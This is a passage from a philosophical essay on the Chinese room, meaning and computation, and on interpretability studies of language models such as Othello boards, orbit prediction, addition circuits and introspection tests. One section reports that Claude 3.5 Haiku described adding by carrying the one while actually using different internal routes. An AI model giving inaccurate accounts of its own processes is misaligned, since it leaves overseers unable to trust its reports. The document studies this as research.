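Even a room without sensors has some connection with restaurants, because the people who wrote its rulebook had been to them. It may seem unfair to demand a more direct connection, since people learn about zebras from books. Harnad can reply that those readers already knew what horses were, while the room has no such knowledge to start from, at least when its operator contributes only an ability to match shapes.

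### Meaning without a purpose

Müller argues that contact can't help a purely computational system, because acquiring meaning takes intentions. He presents this as a dilemma for the view that the mind is a digital computer:

1. The computer operates either on symbols that already mean something to it or on symbols that don't.
2. If they already mean something, the meaning was there before the computation, so the computation can't explain where it came from.
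3. If they mean nothing, the system has no intentions, desires or other states that are about anything.
4. A system without such states can't acquire meaningful symbols.
5. So if the mind is a computer, some of its symbols must have had meaning built in from the start.

The argument depends mainly on line 4, which Müller supports with an example from Hilary Putnam. Our uses of the word "gold" are causally connected to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Something has to make the word refer to the metal rather than the shops or textbooks, and Müller thinks it is the speaker's desire to refer to the metal.

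He also observes that Searle has advantages in the room that a computer lacks. Searle understands the English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language, and may want to learn it. Müller suggests that desire is what people have and computers don't. Desire would give even an operator who knows no Chinese something that the rest of the system lacks, though he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

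The desire to refer cannot easily explain meaning, because a desire to refer to gold is already about gold. Müller can say that the first desires were not products of computation, but he would still have to explain how they came to be about anything.

*Teleosemantics*, a theory that Ruth Millikan and other philosophers developed from the 1980s, explains meaning through natural selection rather than anyone's intentions. A heart thumps and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped the animal's ancestors survive. On this view, meaning works in a similar way. A frog will snap at a fly or at a small pellet thrown past it. On one version of the theory, the brain signal that triggers its tongue is about food, because frogs with that signal survived by catching food, so the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Selection therefore determines which of the signal's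 many causes the signal is about, which is the role Müller gives to desire.

According to teleosemantics, training could give meaning to the symbols in a rulebook. Suppose nobody wrote the rulebook, and an automatic process made random changes to a set of rules for passing on restaurant orders, keeping the changes that got Chinese-speaking customers the food they wanted. The rules for 汉堡 were kept because they led to hamburgers. The string could then be about hamburgers, even though the process intended nothing and the operator has no idea what he is ordering.

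In a related proposal, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski appeals to natural selection to say what a mechanism computes. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection preserves mechanisms because of what they do, and that a mechanism with a single evolved role can still fit several incompatible computational descriptions. This seems right, but it barely weakens the restaurant example. The history of the rules has to connect 汉堡 with hamburgers, which it can do without settling which computation the rules carry out.

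A more serious objection is that an identical rulebook could arise by chance. It would produce the same orders, but without a history of selection its symbols would mean nothing, at least until people had used it for a while. Some philosophers find this implication absurd, while others accept it, much as they accept that a random splash of ink isn't a signature even if it looks like one.

Teleosemantics is a good answer to line 4 of Müller's argument, but it attributes something less than understanding to the system. The frog's signal is about food, but hardly anyone would say that the frog understands food the way a cook does.

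### Is the wall running Wordstar?

In the Chinese room argument, Searle had granted that a computer manipulates symbols, but he withdrew this in his 1990 lecture. He now argued that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1 or a 0, so it is a symbol only for someone who treats it as one. He claimed that the wall behind him was running the word-processing program Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that if the wall was big enough, it was running every other program too.

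Searle holds that a person doing long division by hand consciously follows the rules, and that this explains what he writes down, whereas an electronic computer only behaves as if it were following rules. Müller makes the same distinction and compares the computer with a vending machine, which takes a coin and delivers a can without understanding any rule about coins. If they are right, a human operator who knows nothing about the subject matter still understands the individual steps, which an electronic computer does not.

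The wall example is the weakest part of the argument. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) answers a more detailed version by Putnam, who considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's exact physical state is always changing, so it is in a different state in each of the seven minutes. If we call the first, third, fifth and seventh states A and the others B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, like a simple machine that alternates between two states.

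Chalmers objects that this describes only what the rock happened to do. A real machine would still have gone from A to B if somebody had opened a window at 12:03, and nothing guarantees that the rock would have. If the machine also has rules for states that never came up, it must be true that the rock would have followed those rules if those states had come up.

He then shows that these conditions alone are too easy to meet. Any object that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings satisfies them for every machine that takes no input. The conditions are harder to meet for machines that take input, but still too easy. A device that prints 0 whatever number it receives would, if given a dial and a record of its inputs, count as running a program that works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 regardless.

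Chalmers therefore requires a system's states to have separate parts, each in its own place, that affect one another as the program specifies. A program run by hand can meet this requirement, because the operator's intermediate results are on different sheets of paper, and changing one figure changes the results of later steps that use it. Very few physical objects have the right structure for a complicated program, and there is no reason to think Searle's wall does.

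Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies that over a limited period every open physical system still goes through the same series of states as a program does on a particular run. He thinks what the system would have done in other circumstances shouldn't matter. This argument is somewhat persuasive about consciousness, because it is odd to think that what someone feels now depends on a part of a program that never runs. It is much less persuasive about understanding, which teachers test by asking further questions to find out whether a student would have been right about other cases.

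### Labels and causes

Searle had conceded that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought his main point would survive because someone would still have to assign symbols to the physical states. Bishop and Nasuto illustrate this with a simple electronic gate, and pencil marks can illustrate it too. Suppose an operator receives two marks, each either ● or ○, and writes ● if both are ● and ○ otherwise. The same procedure works out whether both of two statements are true if ● means "true", and whether *at least one* of them is true if ○ means "true".

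Lerchner builds a general argument on examples of this kind. Somebody could read the same series of voltages as a melody, the melody backwards or a stream of stock prices. He uses the term *mapmaker* for the person who divides continuous physical states into a fixed set of symbols, and argues that a mapmaker must already be conscious. He concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and so can't produce it.

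Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that Lerchner confuses the labels on a system's states with the way those states affect one another. Only the labels depend on an observer. For example, changing one of the operator's marks from ○ to ● while the other stays ○ will not change what he writes, whatever anyone takes the marks to mean. Scientists do have to choose which parts of a system to study and how finely to describe them. But those choices lead to predictions about what will happen when someone interferes with the system, so they can turn out to be wrong in a way that calling ● "true" or "false" can't.

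Lerchner anticipates part of this reply, saying that as soon as someone picks out a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state", a mapmaker has already labelled it. Ma and Kanai seem to have the stronger argument. Hearts pumped blood before anyone called them pumps, and the fact that describing something requires an observer doesn't show that the thing itself needs one.

Ma and Kanai's reply establishes the structure of a computation but not its subject matter, since the operator's marks have the same causal organisation whichever of them means "true". To find out what the symbols are about, we would have to look at something else, such as the system's connections with the world, its history or the people who use it. On consciousness, Ma and Kanai claim only that arguments about labels don't rule out the possibility that the right causal organisation might be enough.

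The claim that computation needs an interpreter is also hard to use against the Chinese room, because the operator is an interpreter. He treats two differently written characters as the same symbol and decides whether a smudge is a stroke. By Searle's own standard, then, real rule-following goes on in the room even if no one is outside. But the operator interprets the marks only as shapes to match, which doesn't tell him or anyone else what they mean.

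### What would make it the operator alone?

The candidates support different versions of the claim that only the operator understands. In this table, the operator has already learned what he needs to know about the target, and his understanding doesn't automatically belong to the system.

| If this is correct | Does only the operator understand the steps? | Does only he understand how and why the procedure works? | Does only he understand the subject matter? |
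|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding needs experience, and the system has none of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding a thing needs contact with it, or a history of selection involving it | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, if the system has neither |
| Following a rule takes someone who interprets it | Yes, compared with an electronic computer or with the book and paper alone | Not shown | Not shown |

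Sensory contact matters only for understanding things that can be sensed. Numbers can't be sensed, so a lack of sensors is no reason to deny that a system understands why the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². It is a better reason to deny that a system understands restaurants, but it no longer applies once someone connects the system to sensors in a kitchen.

The need for an interpreter supports the narrower claim that an operator who has never heard of chess may understand how to count squares in a way that an electronic computer doesn't. But if the system includes him, one could say that it follows the rules through him, as a company signs a contract through its director. And if electronic computers do follow rules, contrary to Searle's view, the contrast between them and the operator also fails.

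Only the claim about experience covers all three targets, and it is also the hardest to test. Better answers, cameras or a longer history of training wouldn't show that the system had experiences. Searle says he would attribute understanding to a robot that behaved just like a person, until he found out it was running a program.

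## What have tests on language models shown about prediction and understanding?

Searle thought that finding out a robot was running a program would settle whether it understood anything. Others think the answer depends on what the program contains, which researchers can examine in language models. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the predictions fit a vast amount of text. After that the parameters stay fixed, and producing a token takes only arithmetic that a person could do by hand, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, one token would take about 500 years at one step a second.

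The operator would learn no more about the conversation than Searle did. But researchers can inspect a model's parameters, alter what happens inside it and see how the answers change, whereas nobody has ever seen a Chinese room's rulebook.

### Good orbits, bad gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses, but he couldn't explain why they moved that way. Newton's law of gravitation explained it, and also applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1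 is a perfect fit.

Then they gave it a different task. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to learn to output the force. Vafa and colleagues trained theirs further on some correct forces and asked it for others. It did badly. They also ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and it found a different formula in each of five samples of the network's answers. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions did the same task, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

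Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on rules of thumb that fitted particular tasks. Their test concerns understanding of the subject matter, specifically gravity. It shows how a network extends what it has learned to a new task, so it can't rule out that the network represented the force internally and the further training failed to use it. It also tests only for a model that the researchers have specified in advance, so a network that fails to apply Newton's model may have a different one.

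Three commercial language models, which newer ones have since overtaken, took a small version of the test: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from a solar system and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. This is weak evidence about whether the models understood gravity, because all three could state Newton's law, and a physics student might also fail to recognise ten unlabelled numbers as forces.

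### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own symbol, so at the start of training two neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as two distant ones. The network never formed an accurate map of where the intervals lay, and without one it couldn't work out *r*. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. Then they measured how accurately they could read two things off its internal activity:

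| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network behaves more like Newton, and with a hundred, more like Kepler. The result for two positions is less surprising than it sounds. If Δ*t* is the short time between observations, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

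The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network only has to find the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. It can hardly do this without computing something equivalent to the force. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

The network that fitted ellipses also made the better predictions, since a curve through many points is less sensitive to errors in any of them. As with LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the more accurate system is not the one with the deeper law. Liu and colleagues infer that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a model of the world. Their description of the ellipse network as a mere curve-fitter seems too harsh, since planets do move in ellipses, and Kepler understood something about them that a table of positions doesn't convey. But he lacked the force law, which would matter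 if a passing star disturbed the orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with that law would predict better in such unfamiliar cases.

### Boards, maps and a thermostat

There is also evidence that networks form models of their subject matter without anyone adjusting the task to encourage it. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, describes a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody had shown it a board, but its internal activity came to mirror the layout of the 8 × 8 squares. Llama 2 models, trained only on text, contained the latitudes and longitudes of places and the dates of events. When researchers altered the neurons concerned, the models' answers about place and time changed accordingly. This is better evidence than finding the information alone, because it shows that the models use it.

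Vafa and colleagues also tested a transformer on Othello, and its preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. But when they trained networks further to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes while still allowing exactly the right set of next moves. The networks seem to have kept track of enough of the board to find the legal moves, which is all their original training had rewarded. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because researchers may be able to read a board off a network that relies on only part of it.

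So learning to predict can produce a model of the subject matter, though the model may cover little beyond the predictions. Accounts of understanding differ on whether having such a model constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. Kim grants that a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat, and a map of the world learned from text does not help solve the problem of grounding.

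Kim uses these findings to weaken the Chinese room argument. Kim thinks the story persuades readers because they picture a book of rules that somebody wrote in advance for symbols with no systematic relations between them, whereas modern networks don't work that way. Kim divides understanding into three dimensions: how well a system's internal states mirror relations in the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has experiences. According to Kim, the Chinese room scores close to zero on the first two and high on experience, because the man inside is conscious.

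But this combines claims about two different subjects, the operator's experience and the rulebook's supposed lack of structure. Searle never says what is in the rulebook, and one good enough for conversation might contain a great deal of structure. If the man worked through a language model by hand, the map of the world would be in the parameters and the consciousness would be in him, but he still wouldn't know what the characters meant. The findings about maps and boards are a reason to take the systems reply more seriously, but not a reason to think the operator understands.

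### Carrying the one

A system might have a good model of its subject matter without knowing how its own computation works. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. It uses two routes at the same time. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other works out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But they found that it had used the same two routes in that conversation too.

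Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Training strengthened whatever produced correct sums. The explanations imitate those that people give in the training text, and nothing forced them to match how the model adds.

Claude's reply correctly described how to add, but not how Claude had added. By contrast, the man who memorised Levesque's Book B in disguised symbols could recite every step he took but couldn't say that he was adding. Claude's mistake is therefore evidence that it didn't understand its own procedure, but at most weak evidence against its understanding of addition. The part of the model that combines a final 6 with a final 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which first appeared in 1960. There it helped to predict the year of publication,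 since 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the part that combines 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

### Noticing an injected thought

A model's correct description of its own inner workings may also be weak evidence of introspection, because the model could have learned it from text about language models. Lindsey (2026) therefore sets four conditions for genuine introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The description must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. That influence must not pass through text the model has already written, since anyone could read that text. And the model must represent the state *as* its own. If someone stimulates the neurons for "love" and the model writes "I am thinking about love", it may have written "love" only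 because the stimulation made that word the most likely.

To test this, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text. He added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed one that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported this before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the thought. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, that other details in their replies may be invented, and that he has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

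*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines what produces such answers in models whose parameters are public. It finds that noticing an injection and naming it depend on largely separate parts of the network. When a model notices an injection, features that respond to many kinds of disturbance suppress others that would lead it to answer "no". Before the final stages of training, Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in about 40% of the trials that had one and 42% of those that didn't, so its answers didn't show whether a thought had been injected. After those stages, it gave no false alarms, but at one setting it detected only 10.8% of injections. When the researchers disabled the model's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of control trials. A model that denies noticing an injection may therefore do so because of its training.

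Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports a much more negative result from eight public models and over 78,000 measurements. Some trials altered a model's internal activity, while sham trials altered nothing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' answers scored 0.5007 for telling the two apart. Yet a simple statistical test on the internal activity of two of the models identified the altered trials with 75% accuracy for one and 95.8% for the other. One model that Ferrara trained to report such alterations got all 200 test trials right. Another always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but gave a lower confidence when something had been altered.

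Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, so size may explain part of the disagreement. The methods also differed, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters. Whatever the explanation, a system can contain information that appears in none of its reports. This falls short of hidden self-knowledge under Freeborn's definition, which excludes results that only an outsider can read off the system. Here, Ferrara used a statistical test to read the information from outside the system.

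Even a perfect score would show only that a model can detect when something inside it has changed, much as a person can notice that their heart is racing without knowing how a heart works.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) examines language models' reports about their own behaviour. In its experiments, models were trained to have certain preferences and then asked about them in a separate conversation. The models acted on the preferences long before they could describe them accurately. An accurate description might be a coincidence, so the paper also proposes checking whether it has the same internal cause as the behaviour.

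### Training a model to explain itself

If models don't learn to describe their computations by themselves, perhaps someone can teach them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on the results of real experiments. One kind of question was what a model's answer would be if researchers replaced part of its internal activity. Another concerned multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end, and asked how the answer would change without the hint. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right when the model to be explained was Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba:

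| Explainer | Replacing internal activity | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

These questions are about how the procedure works, and they are the right kind for testing understanding. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher James Woodward's view that grasping how things are connected essentially means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A trained Qwen can answer many such questions about Qwen, and does so better than Llama.

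Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself. Another of their results suggests the more modest reading that having similar internals helps, which would also give a closely related model an advantage. When the task was to describe what individual features of Llama 3.1 8B responded to, its predecessor Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, with scores of 77.0 and 76.2 out of 100. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse on most measures. Strictly speaking, no model in the study explained itself, because the explainer was a copy that had undergone extra training and was describing the original.

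### A clock with several hands

Most networks have had no such training, and many can't produce sentences at all, so people have to work out for themselves what the networks are doing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. This gap exists because people design the training but not what the model learns from it. Anthropic's developers say in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that they don't understand how their models do most of what they do.

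In an early success, which Kim also describes, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer in 2023. It did modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, but their clock had 113 hours. At first the network only memorised the sums in its training data. Much later in training, it quite suddenly began to get new sums right too.

Nanda and colleagues worked out that it was treating numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is where the 2 is. The network did this with cosines and sines, using the rule

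cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the matching rule for sines. It then scored every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and α + β. The right answer scores 1. The trouble is that its neighbours on the clock score cos 30°, or 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. A second hand that turns five times as fast helps a lot. If we add the scores from both hands, the right answer gets 2 and no wrong answer gets more than 1. With 113 hours the neighbours are closer still, at 0.998, and the network used several hands.

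This network can only output a number, so it can't describe its method. A person who has read the analysis can describe the method and explain why it works. If that person carried out the network's arithmetic by hand, they would understand the method, but there would be no reason to think the system understood it, except through them.

Predicting the network's answers would be a poor test of this understanding, because anyone who can add on a clock face can predict them all without knowing about the angles. A better test would be to predict which mistakes the network would make if someone removed one of the hands. The case is also unusually favourable, because the network was tiny and mathematicians already understood its task completely.

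### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly completed it with "Austin". Inside the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. To test this pathway, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas was also active.

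According to *ADAG* (2026), other researchers have since found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B. Both teams interpreted the features by hand. *ADAG* uses the example to test a method that automatically groups the features and describes them. This could save a lot of work, though nobody gains understanding from a description until they have read it and can use it.

Some discoveries about language models would have been very hard to make from their output alone. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit", features for that word were active before it began the second line, and suppressing them changed the ending. An operator doing the arithmetic for each word in turn would not have known that the line was going to end in "rabbit".

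Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It traces a simplified substitute for the model, which is why they need experiments like the one with California. Even the successes explain only a small fraction of what goes on in the model. So people now understand how this model gets from Dallas to Austin, but not yet how it works as a whole.

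### Stepping through the calculation

One proposal would make such investigation unnecessary for small models. In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton discussed *simulatability*, the idea that a person fully understands a model if they can take its input and parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. This idea fits very simple models well. For example, a nurse who decides whether to send a patient to hospital by answering three yes-or-no questions on a card can see every step of the decision.

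But stepping through every calculation is what an operator does, so Searle in his room would pass if there were no time limit. The clock network needs a few hundred thousand multiplications for one sum, which is several months' work at ten seconds each. At the end, the operator would have the right answer but probably wouldn't suspect that the numbers were angles, while someone who had read the analysis would know why the method works without having done a single multiplication. The operator wouldn't understand it any better if he could multiply fast enough to finish in an afternoon.

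Lipton can reply that the time limit serves another criterion he gives, that a person can contemplate a simulatable model all at once. A model that takes months to step through is too big for that. This criterion is better, but it means that understanding comes from holding the whole model in mind, and stepping through the model is at most a sign that someone can do so. Like Dirac's criterion, it is also about understanding the procedure, so a person could meet it without knowing the subject matter.
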